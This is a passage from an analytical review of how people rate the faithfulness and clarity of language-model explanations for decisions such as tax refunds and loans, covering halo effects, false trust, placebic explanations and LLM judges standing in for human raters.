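Each comparison also took place in only one setting. Fahland and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the input and the process together. Causal links coincided with a large loss of interpretability for parking fines and almost none for loans, but the parking prompt also contained feature scores and the loan prompt didn't. The loss could come from the causal links, from having three views in one prompt, or from something about parking fines.

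The tax survey is somewhat better in this respect, because each model wrote three explanations. Flan's low fidelity score is therefore based on more than one text. Three is still a small number, and the published averages combine the cases, so they don't show whether Flan was consistently poor or failed badly on one.

The analysis also treats the 256 ratings as if they came from 256 people, although each person rated two explanations. Someone who is generous with one explanation is probably generous with the other, so the two ratings aren't independent. This is less of a problem for comparing models, because nobody rated the same model twice and the ratings for any one model all come from different people. When the same people rate two models, their generosity cancels out of the difference between the models' ratings, which makes the usual test cautious if anything. The problem matters more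 for personal characteristics such as digital literacy, because the analysis counts each person's characteristics twice, but the researchers found no significant effect of those.

Length is a simpler explanation for some of these results. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people gave higher ratings to longer explanations of recommendations. The correlation between word count and rating was 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. People also tended to rate texts higher when they were harder to read. People judging a film recommendation have little at stake, but the same habit would account for Flan's low scores on both qualities.

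Length could also explain part of the first survey's results. A model that receives more information will often write more, and a longer text is likely to seem more complete and less compact even if the extra sentences add nothing useful. The parking ratings fit this pattern, since completeness had the largest fidelity gain and compactness fell by 0.81 points. The loan ratings don't, because completeness stayed the same while soundness rose.

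A follow-up survey could separate the effects of length and content fairly easily. The researchers would generate perhaps ten explanations from each prompt, with and without causal links, all with the same number of words. Each participant would rate a few of them, and the analysis would treat both the texts and the participants as samples. If the versions with causal links still scored lower on interpretability, the added information would be a much more likely cause than text length or one unrepresentative draft.

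## Can people tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one?

In both surveys, raters could compare the model's explanation with a correct one, but a real taxpayer receives only the letter and has to decide whether to believe it.

### Why readers may judge only plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who knew the decision process well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Readers can only compare the explanation with their own beliefs about how such decisions work, which tells them how plausible it is. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to tests that rely on human-supplied answers, because those answers reflect what people think the system should do.

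How plausible an explanation seems depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms in a medical explanation may convince a lay reader, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning.

The argument doesn't apply to a tax official who has the rules and the file, or to a rater who has a reference explanation. It also doesn't apply to someone who knows what the system would decide if details of the case were different. For example, if the tax authority would have sent the return back even with half the income, high income wasn't the reason.

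### Reasons for and against an answer

People can mistakenly accept a wrong automated decision or a false explanation of a correct one. Suppose a software fault makes the validation check overlook two statements that are in the file. A letter reporting that the check found no statements would be faithful, but a taxpayer who believed the statements were missing would be accepting a wrong decision. If the statements really are missing and the taxpayer believes the letter about high income, they accept a false explanation of a correct decision. Many experiments on trust in AI measure only whether people accept wrong answers.

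In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long reasoning text before it answers.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw R1's reasoning text, and a third saw the answers with a summary of that text. For the fourth group, another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote an argument that the answer was right, and for the fifth it wrote arguments for and against the answer. The last column shows how often people rated the explanation as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

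| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues compare the two-sided format to peer review, in which a reviewer sets out a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else weighs them. A model can write a convincing argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so a one-sided argument does little to help the reader judge the answer. When the model also argues against a wrong answer, it can at least point out the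 mistake.

The results don't fully support the paper's conclusions. The paper says arguments for and against an answer were the only format that helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summary did too. The full reasoning text led to the same overall accuracy as the arguments for and against (60.4%). The paper also says that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments increased false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest in the group without explanations, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups.

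Chance could also explain much of the pattern. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the main text reports no significance tests. By a rough calculation, the largest gap, between 46.9% and 58.0%, is about 1.6 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2. Arguments for and against are worth trying, but this study is weak evidence that they work.

Arguments like those in this study might help a taxpayer notice a wrong decision, but they wouldn't necessarily expose a false account of how the model reached it, because they addressed only whether the answer was right.

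People may not trust the better of two answers more, even when they see both side by side. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had 21 crowd workers compare pairs of answers to general questions. Łajewska and Balog wrote the better answer in each pair from relevant sources, and the weaker one from partly relevant sources or none. The workers trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. This rose to 165 after they saw truthful notes on both answers, for example that one had no traceable source.

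Some workers preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. The notes almost gave away which answer was worse, so it is surprising that the workers didn't benefit more from them. But six workers made 60% of the comparisons, so the exact numbers may reflect a few people's habits. The experiment applies to automated decisions only by analogy, since the workers judged information, not an account of how a system had decided something.

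### Which accounts do people believe?

The last column of the table is more relevant to faithfulness. People found the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although DeepSeek V3 wrote it afterwards and played no part in reaching that answer. They found R1's own reasoning text the least helpful, but they may simply have found it hard to read, and it may not be a faithful record either.

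Reading a model's reasoning text closely may not reveal how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from models' solutions to school arithmetic problems and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with degrees then tried to pick which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on. They were right 29.0% of the time, barely better than guessing (25%), and nobody reached 50%.

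However, participants often agreed. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 40% of those questions. So many readers can find an explanation obvious even when it is wrong.

The test may exaggerate how much readers misunderstand. In one example, the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres long. The correct choice is an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, not the sentence that gives the distance. Deleting that remark makes the model start planning its next step instead, but the distance still came from the problem. A reader who chose the sentence with the distance would have misunderstood very little about the solution.

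Comparison seems to help people notice false accounts. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined they were reporters using an AI assistant to write headlines. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, justified some of its suggestions, sometimes falsely on the researchers' instructions. When people rated the responses one at a time, their ratings of competence, usefulness and trust didn't differ significantly between the kinds of response. When they ranked responses side by side, they put those with false justifications lower.

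A taxpayer, like someone rating a single response, has no reference explanation for comparison. But ranking forces people to express a preference, and the false justifications may have looked strange for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the ordinary justifications reflected the model's real reasoning, which they couldn't check.

People react to explanations that make no sense. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested programs that labelled tweets as offensive or inoffensive. Some participants saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced the program, others saw highlights on four random words, and others saw no highlights. The analysis included 286 people.

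When the program was 76% accurate, people who saw faithful highlights rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for random highlights. When it was 97% accurate, the ratings were 3.9 and 3.7, and trust was the same for both kinds of highlights. Readers apparently paid less attention to random highlights when they agreed with almost every decision.

Faithful highlights didn't protect people from wrong answers. When the 97% accurate program made a mistake, people who had labelled the tweet correctly switched to the program's wrong label 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. These percentages are imprecise because each person had only about one chance to switch, but they show why we can't measure whether people recognise a faithful explanation by how often they accept wrong answers.

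Random highlights are both unfaithful and implausible, so people may have been reacting only to the implausibility. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made less sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A credit letter that truthfully reports a surprising reason could lose readers' trust in the same way.

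Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, the more dangerous combination. Participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI prediction. Fewer people followed the prediction when it came with one of these explanations than when it came with none, so plausible but unfaithful explanations don't always persuade people. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, though, so they may not have recognised the explanations as false.

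### Reasons with no content

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information. A tax authority might write, "We sent your return back because it did not meet the requirements for processing." This is true, but the taxpayer already knew it.

The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies.

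Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried this with an app that recommends meals. The placebic version told users it needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other version explained that the algorithm used the details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional values. This table shows how many of the ten people in each group agreed with three statements.

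| Statement | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| I feel I have understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Each group had only ten people, so the small differences between the two kinds of explanation are not meaningful. The similarity is still striking, because all 30 participants had a background in information technology. The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the informative explanations described calculations that never took place. Most of the people who read those explanations still felt they understood how the algorithm worked.

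The pensions experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, described earlier, was larger and involved a real calculator. A placebic explanation might be that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. The informative one adds that this person has a long lifespan, so filing later will increase their monthly payments. On the later test, people who had read informative explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for people who had read no explanation.

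The two groups' ratings were equivalent on only one of three measures, satisfaction with the AI agent, which included the statement "I enjoyed the AI agent." The informative group gave somewhat higher ratings for whether the explanations had helped them understand, but the study was too small to establish either a difference or equivalence. People's answers to a specific question may therefore reveal an empty explanation when their answers to a general question about satisfaction do not.

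Both experiments are about empty explanations, which fail because they are incomplete. Someone who accepts an empty reason might still reject a false one. The stakes were also low. Papenmeier and colleagues note that in Langer's experiment, the content of the reason did matter when the request was more demanding.

People may also skip explanations that they don't need. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 87% of the participants who were given an attention test hidden in an explanation failed it. The AI's suggestion matched the choice they had already made, so they had little reason to read on. A refused applicant has a much stronger motive to read carefully, but careful reading won't reveal a false reason if the letter is consistent and the applicant can't see the rules.

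### True details that hide the rule

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) counts only three experiments that directly manipulated the correctness of explanations to see how people responded. In one of them, false explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. But those explanations contradicted the pictures, so an attentive reader could have caught the error without knowing how the AI worked.

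*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) is closer to the credit letters, because its explanations were scores for each input, like SHAP values. The researchers modelled how people respond to such scores, then altered them to push people towards a chosen decision. They found people easy to influence, whether the aim was to help or to mislead them. This suggests that people can't usually recognise altered scores.

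The most direct evidence on rule-based decisions comes from Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They built a program that uses only race and gender to predict whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. Eighty-three people each judged whether eight candidates would pass.

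One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had developed the program. A second group also saw figures on the program's accuracy, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule. The program was right 93.7% of the time, while predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

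The group with the most information agreed with the program 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also rated their trust in it at 25.3 points on average, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups given more information.

Nobody worked out the full rule, and only three people got part of it. Seeing eight predictions might have helped them, but real candidates differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Two profiles that differed only in race would have been much more revealing.

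The displays failed by omission, like the tax letter that mentions only March, but they left out every ground for the decision. A lender that did this would break the US rule against omitting a principal reason, and the applicant would probably not notice.

Correll and colleagues' experiment shows that irrelevant detail can make people trust an explanation that omits the real reason. It doesn't show whether people would recognise the real reason, because no group was told the actual rule. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people either the true tax letter or the false one about high income, and asking how likely the letter is to give the real reason. If people without the file rated both letters similarly, and only people with the file rated the false one lower, Jacovi and Goldberg's claim would hold for taxpayers but not for tax officials.

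## Do the two ratings measure two different things?

A rater with a reference explanation can see that the March letter leaves out June. But the rater also scores the letter's clarity on the same questionnaire, and may score every question according to how much they like the letter. Rated fidelity and rated interpretability would then both measure the rater's overall opinion. An agency couldn't use the fidelity score to catch false letters, and the trade-off that Fahland and colleagues reported between the two scores would be hard to interpret.

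The halo effect is the tendency for one overall impression to influence every rating. For example, someone who finds a tax letter easy to read may also rate it as more truthful without checking whether it is.

Discriminant validity is the property that a strong halo would destroy. Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters, in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, describe it as the extent to which scales that should differ in concept also differ in the data. The usual evidence is the correlation between the two scores. Random error in people's answers weakens correlations, so two noisy scores can look more distinct than they are. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, therefore define the property by the correlation that remains after allowing for this error. The simplest correction is

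observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If we use the business-process survey's alphas (0.81 and 0.80) as rough measures of reliability, correcting for measurement error would raise an observed correlation of 0.4 to 0.5, which is low enough that the two ratings could easily measure separate qualities. The same correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.8 to 0.99, and the scores would then be practically interchangeable.

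Some researchers use "discriminant validity" for a weaker property. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), which presents another questionnaire about explanations, reports discriminant validity because total scores averaged 71.0 for good explanations and 58.0 for poor ones. A questionnaire that measured only general approval could pass that test.

### What the two surveys tested

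The card sorting before the business-process survey tested only the wording of the statements, not how people answer them after reading an explanation.

Fahland and colleagues also used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying components that explain why some answers rise and fall together. They analysed each dimension separately and found a single component each time. That component explained between 50% (compactness) and 86% (curiosity) of the variation in the answers to the dimension's three statements.

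These analyses couldn't have detected a halo effect. An analysis of three soundness statements can only show whether answers to those three vary together. If each person's clarity answers had matched their soundness answers exactly, each analysis would still have found one component.

A joint analysis of all 18 quality statements could help show whether the two scores are distinct. If they are, the nine fidelity statements should group around one component and the nine interpretability statements around another. If people mostly report an overall impression, all 18 should group around a single component. Neither survey's paper reports a joint analysis or the correlation between the two scores, but anyone could calculate both from the tax survey's 256 ratings, which Limonad and colleagues put online.

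They also suggest that an agency choose a language model by deciding how much weight to give each score. That advice helps only if the scores measure different things, because otherwise every set of weights would lead to much the same choice.

### A similar questionnaire that failed the test

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, ran this kind of test on ratings of explanations of decisions by a program that detects fake product reviews. For each review, 166 people compared a language model's written explanation to highlights on the words that had influenced the program, and judged which was better on six qualities, including understandability, satisfaction and trust.

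After allowing for measurement error, understandability had a correlation of 0.99 with satisfaction and 0.97 with trust. Researchers usually want correlations below 0.85 or 0.90 before treating two qualities as distinct. Only cognitive load, the mental effort an explanation takes, was clearly distinct, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35. Naveed and colleagues compare the overlap to known halo effects and warn readers not to give much weight to differences between the qualities.

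All six scales had alphas between 0.71 and 0.88. The good alphas for the two scores in the business-process survey are therefore no evidence that those scores are distinct.

The result doesn't apply directly to faithfulness, which wasn't one of the six qualities. The side-by-side format probably also raised the correlations, since someone confused by the highlights might prefer the text on every question. Cognitive load may look more distinct than it is. A high answer was bad for cognitive load but good for the other qualities, so people who ticked the same side throughout would have weakened its correlations with them.

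*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a study that varied several properties of explanations, including faithfulness, and asked participants about each property. Participants also gave faithful explanations high ratings for sparsity, meaning that the explanations narrowed down what the reader had to look at. The researchers suspect that participants interpreted the sparsity question as a question about usefulness.

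### How much trust explains

Both surveys measured how strongly trust in the language model was related to each score. The statistic they used, partial eta squared, is

variation explained by trust ÷ (variation explained by trust + variation left unexplained)

It ignores variation that the analysis attributes to other factors, such as which explanation people read.

| Case | Rated fidelity | Rated interpretability |
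|---|---|---|
| Pizzas | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Parking fines | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Loans | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Tax refunds | 0.51 | 0.485 |

In the tax survey, then, trust accounted for about half of the variation in both scores that the other factors didn't explain. Curiosity accounted for about 2%, and digital literacy and process expertise for less than half a per cent each. The language models, which the survey set out to compare, explained roughly 10% of the variation in fidelity and under 2% in interpretability. (These last two figures are calculations from the published averages, without adjustment for trust.)

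The trust figures also give a rough range for the missing correlation between the two ratings. A partial eta squared of 0.51 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between trust and rated fidelity, and 0.485 corresponds to about 0.70 between trust and rated interpretability. If trust were the only thing the two ratings had in common, their correlation would be 0.71 × 0.70, or about 0.5. It could be almost 1 if other influences moved both ratings in the same direction, or close to 0 if they moved them in opposite directions. The published results therefore don't establish whether the ratings measure two different things.

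Fahland and colleagues asked about trust only after each explanation, with statements such as "I have confidence in the explanations generated by the LLM tool." The trust ratings may therefore partly be another rating of the text, and a halo effect would produce their strong relationship with both scores.

The business-process figures are also hard to explain if trust is an attitude people bring to the survey. The same 47 people rated all three cases, yet trust explained 11% of the remaining variation in fidelity for parking fines and 54% for loans. With so few people, some of that difference may be due to chance.

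Adjusting for trust could greatly understate a false letter's effect on rated fidelity. Suppose a false letter lowers both rated fidelity and trust by 1 point, and each point of trust is associated with 0.6 points of rated fidelity. An analysis that holds trust constant will then give an estimated drop in rated fidelity of only 0.4 points.

Something like this may have happened in the tax survey. Llama's lead over Flan in rated fidelity was 1.01 points before adjustment for trust and the other covariates, and 0.77 after. The adjusted figure is better if the people who rated Flan's explanations were already less trusting, but the unadjusted figure is better if Flan's thin explanations made them less trusting. A future survey could avoid the ambiguity by asking about trust before anyone reads an explanation.

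### Where the scores moved apart

A halo effect can't account for all the results. For parking fines, the explanation with the higher fidelity rating had a much lower interpretability rating. If both scores reflected only one impression, they should have moved in the same direction. The two unadjusted changes (0.48 and 1.07) add up to 1.55 points, at least 3.9 times the standard error by a rough calculation that assumes the scores aren't negatively correlated. The scores moved in opposite directions whichever group saw the causal links, but this result comes from only one pair of texts.

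Flan's explanations, the shortest in the tax survey, are weaker evidence that the two ratings measure different things. They scored 0.89 points below the other models' average on fidelity and only 0.31 below on interpretability. The difference between these gaps is probably not due to chance, but a single bad impression could have lowered both scores, and lowered fidelity more if the fidelity statements were more sensitive to it.

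These comparisons use group averages, so they don't rule out a halo effect in individual ratings. Among people who read the same parking text, those who liked it may still have rated it higher on everything.

Whether people separate the two qualities may also depend on who they are. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked 9 experts in AI and 11 lay people to compare answers from a fixed template with answers from an OpenAI model. The answers explained predictions about credit and diabetes. Both groups could see the information that the answers were supposed to convey, and the instructions told them to count anything else as incorrect. These are the average ratings from 1 to 5:

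| Raters | Quality | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 |
| Experts | Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Lay people | Coherence | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Lay people | Factual correctness | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both the experts and the lay people found the model's answers more coherent. The experts also rated them less accurate, while the lay people's accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. For explanations based on SHAP values, where the model sometimes misread which direction counted as good, the experts' accuracy rating fell from 4.55 to 2.35. The lay people's fell from 3.91 to 3.29, a drop that could be due to chance.

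The groups were tiny, and their members barely agreed with one another about accuracy. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, even the three most consistent people in each group scored only 0.02 (experts) and 0.04 (lay people). Neither survey's participants were typical taxpayers. Still, the pattern is a reason to be careful about testing a questionnaire on specialists and then giving it to taxpayers.

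### The same problem in machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have faced this question for about two decades. They traditionally ask people to rate a translation from 1 to 5 on adequacy, which is how much of a reference translation's meaning it conveys, and on fluency, which is how good its language is. The two surveys use a very similar method, and they also show raters a correct version for comparison.

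Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, collected more than 17,000 ratings each of adequacy and fluency for translations between English and four other languages. They ranked the competing systems on each measure, and the two rankings correlated at between 0.71 and 1.00 in the 12 comparisons with reported correlations. The researchers concluded that people "have a hard time separating these two aspects" and that the distinction might be false.

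Callison-Burch and colleagues also found that raters often disagreed. Two people gave the same sentence the same adequacy score only 38% of the time, when chance alone would give 20%. The raters had no instructions on how to measure meaning or how many grammatical errors should lower the score by a point. Agreement was better when people ranked translations of the same sentence, so the researchers recommended ranking instead. But ranking tax letters from best to worst doesn't show whether a letter ranked low because it was false or because it was hard to read.

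The high correlations are also weaker evidence of confusion than they seem, because they are calculated from scores for whole systems. A good translation system usually produces text that is both more accurate and more fluent than a bad system's, so even raters who separated the two qualities perfectly would rank the systems in a similar order on both.

Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, looked instead at different translations of the same sentence. One example is "I issued you a refund of the book", translated into German. These are the scores for three versions, out of 25:

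| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the ordinary verb for "gave" | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Uses "issued" in an everyday tense | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Uses "issued" in a formal written tense | 25.0 | 23.0 |

For most sentences in a large collection of machine translations, the more accurate translations tended to be less fluent. Across the whole collection, however, accuracy and fluency were positively correlated (0.39). This kind of reversal, which appears when groups are combined, is called Simpson's paradox. It probably arises here because some sentences are easy to translate both accurately and fluently, while others are hard.

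People marked individual errors and labelled each by type, and each score lost 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. This method may help people judge accuracy and fluency separately, since they have to point to what is wrong. It may also slightly exaggerate the trade-off between them, because a flaw that counts against accuracy can't also count against fluency.

Lim and colleagues also explain why a trade-off might appear among good translations in particular. For an original *x* and a translation *y*, probability theory gives

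*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *y*) × *p*(*y*)

The left side is how likely the translation is, given the original. On the right, *p*(*x* | *y*) stands for accuracy and *p*(*y*) for fluency. Among translations with about the same value on the left, the more accurate ones must be less fluent. An agency could create a similar pattern by accident if it keeps only the letters with good overall scores. The less faithful letters it keeps will tend to be the clearer ones, even if the two qualities are unrelated in the full set of drafts.

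In the tax survey, a single correlation across all 256 ratings could therefore mislead, because it would mix three cases, four models and 128 people. If a case is easy to explain, its letters may be both faithful and clear, and the resulting correlation would look like a halo effect. An analyst should also calculate the correlation separately for each of the 12 explanations.

More recent work on translation favours separate scores. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) proves mathematically that accuracy and naturalness trade off, and recommends plotting systems on two axes instead of giving each a single number. The proof concerns accuracy and naturalness themselves, so raters could still fail to distinguish them.

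### Confident wording and missed errors

The best evidence that style affects judgements of truth comes from an experiment that deliberately varied style. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to write either assertively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Crowd workers then marked errors in the texts without seeing these instructions. The researchers carefully checked 300 texts for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

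The crowd workers missed many factual errors, more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than the normal ones, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims. One weakness is that the researchers knew what they were hoping to find, but this could explain the pattern only if they misjudged errors differently for each style.

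Another part of the study tests for a halo more directly. Some texts answered a different request from the one shown. This made them irrelevant but no less factually correct, and the instructions told raters to judge facts independently of the request. Crowd workers still marked these texts down for factual errors and for contradicting themselves, though not for repetition or bad formatting. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early opinion of a text and then expect it to contain errors.

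A tax letter that states a false reason in confident wording might therefore get a higher fidelity rating than one that states the true reason in hesitant wording. Clear wording could have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't test clarity. It did vary complexity, which didn't significantly change how many factual errors the crowd workers reported.

### A test that could settle the question

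Neither survey deliberately combined false content with clear wording, or true content with unclear wording. Researchers could do this with letters like the five tax letters described earlier, taking perhaps ten cases and writing four letters for each: faithful and clear, faithful and unclear, altered and clear, and altered and unclear. Some altered letters would give a false reason, such as high income, and others would leave out a ground, such as June.

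All the letters about a case should have the same tone and similar lengths, so that neither confidence nor word count explains the results. A program would check that the clear and unclear versions make the same claims. A separate group of readers would answer questions with right answers, to confirm that the unclear versions are harder to understand.

Each participant would rate eight letters, two of each type and never two about the same case. They would have the case file, so that they could judge faithfulness at all, but no model answer that explains the unclear wording to them. The analysis would then fit this equation twice, once for rated fidelity and once for rated interpretability:

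rating = *a* + *b* × altered + *c* × unclear + *d* × (altered × unclear) + rater + case + text + error

"Altered" and "unclear" are each 0 or 1. The rater term accounts for people who give everything high marks, the case term for cases that are easy to explain, and the text term for drafts that are unusually good or bad. Limonad and colleagues also propose a model with effects for users and texts, but theirs is for predicting ratings.

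This table shows three possible outcomes, with invented average ratings on the 1-to-7 scale. In each pair, the first number is for fidelity and the second is for interpretability.

| Letter | Separate scores | Partial halo | Complete halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and clear | 5.5 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| Faithful but unclear | 5.5 / 3.5 | 5.0 / 4.0 | 4.5 / 4.5 |
| Altered but clear | 3.5 / 5.5 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 4.5 / 4.5 |
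| Altered and unclear | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.5 / 3.5 |

If the scores are separate, altering the content lowers only fidelity, by 2 points, and unclear wording lowers only interpretability. With a partial halo effect, where each quality also influences the other's score, altering the content lowers fidelity by 1.5 points and interpretability by 0.5. With a complete halo effect, each change lowers both scores by 1 point. Across the four types of letter, the correlation between the two scores is 0 if they are separate, 0.6 with a partial halo effect and 1 with a complete one.

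The top and bottom rows are identical in all three scenarios, so a study that compares only good explanations with bad ones can't detect a halo, however many people take part. Detecting one requires letters that are good in one respect and bad in the other.

The number of letters matters because individual drafts can vary for reasons unrelated to the design. If they vary by about 0.4 points, the average effect of unclear wording has a standard error of at least 0.4 with only one letter of each type, so a halo of 0.5 points would be impossible to distinguish from the effect of a clumsy draft. With ten letters of each type, the standard error due to drafts falls to about 0.13.

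Even then, a lower fidelity rating for unclear letters wouldn't always indicate a halo effect. A rater who can't work out that "periods 03 and 06" means March and June may honestly doubt that the letter gives the right reason. The researchers could ask each rater which papers the letter says are missing, and see whether the lower rating remains among those who answer correctly.

Altered content could also lower rated interpretability without a halo effect, because the comprehensibility dimension partly measures agreement with the rater's own understanding. The clarity and compactness ratings would be a better test for a halo effect, since a false letter can be as unambiguous and compact as a true one.

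## Can a language model stand in for the human rater?

An experiment with 40 letters needs many raters, and an agency that switches to a new language model would have to recruit them again. Limonad and colleagues found their tax survey tedious to run, so they tried to replace its respondents with software.

### Imitating 128 respondents

They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the explanation and the reference explanation that a respondent had read. The prompt also listed the respondent's gender, education, digital skills and expertise in business processes, and whether they paid tax. The model had to answer as that person, with one rating from 1 to 7 for how well the text matched the reference and another for how understandable it was. (Both models had also written some of the explanations they were rating.)

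For fidelity, the correlation with the real person's rating was 0.25 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for Llama. For interpretability, Limonad and colleagues report a significant correlation only for GPT-4o, at 0.13. Even a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's ratings, though they call these results promising.

People who read the same explanation often disagreed about it, and a judge that sees only the text can't agree with all of them. If *s* is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between texts, the highest correlation such a judge can reach with individual ratings is √*s*.

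The researchers also tried to predict the ratings with regression, which gives a rough value for *s*. The regression used each explanation's wording and the respondent's digital skills and process expertise, and it explained 13.2% of the variation in fidelity and 11.7% in interpretability. The researchers attribute the weak results to a shortage of data. But the survey had only 12 texts, and the regression had enough variables to give each text its own average, so 13% is probably close to the most the texts could explain. That puts the ceiling at √0.132, or 0.36. Chance alone would account for about 4 of the 13 percentage points, so the real ceiling is probably nearer 0.3. GPT-4o did quite well on fidelity and poorly on interpretability relative to that ceiling.

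A judge can exceed this ceiling only by predicting how one person's ratings will differ from everyone else's. Digital skills and process expertise didn't help predict those differences. Trust in the language model was strongly related to both ratings, but the prompt didn't include it.

Models can do better when given more information about a person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a dataset with hundreds of answers from each of 2,058 Americans, on topics ranging from personality to pricing. Models predicted individuals' answers with about 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the maximum possible given how consistently people answered. But an agency won't have hundreds of answers from each taxpayer, and the questions in the dataset weren't about explanations.

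Limonad and colleagues recommend a new survey in which about 1,000 people each rate four to six texts. More raters would make the averages steadier, but a model also needs to learn from many more than 12 letters to rate new ones.

### Why averages agree better than individuals

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher correlation of 0.69 between model and human ratings. GPT-5.4 rated explanations of predictions on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and usefulness for taking the next step. For comparison, 48 people rated explanations of one prediction, about whether a telephone customer would leave. Four of these explanations were text only, which gives 32 pairs of average ratings, one for each text and quality.

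Averages agree better because personal differences largely cancel out. If *n* people rate each text, the ceiling rises from √*s* to

√(*n* × *s* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *s*))

With *s* at 0.09, the ceiling is 0.30 for one person's rating, 0.81 for the average of 20 people's ratings and 0.91 for the average of 48. About 20 people rated each tax explanation. I roughly calculate that GPT-4o's 0.25 for fidelity would have been nearly 0.7 if Limonad and colleagues had compared its ratings with averages. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been no better than GPT-4o at matching human ratings.

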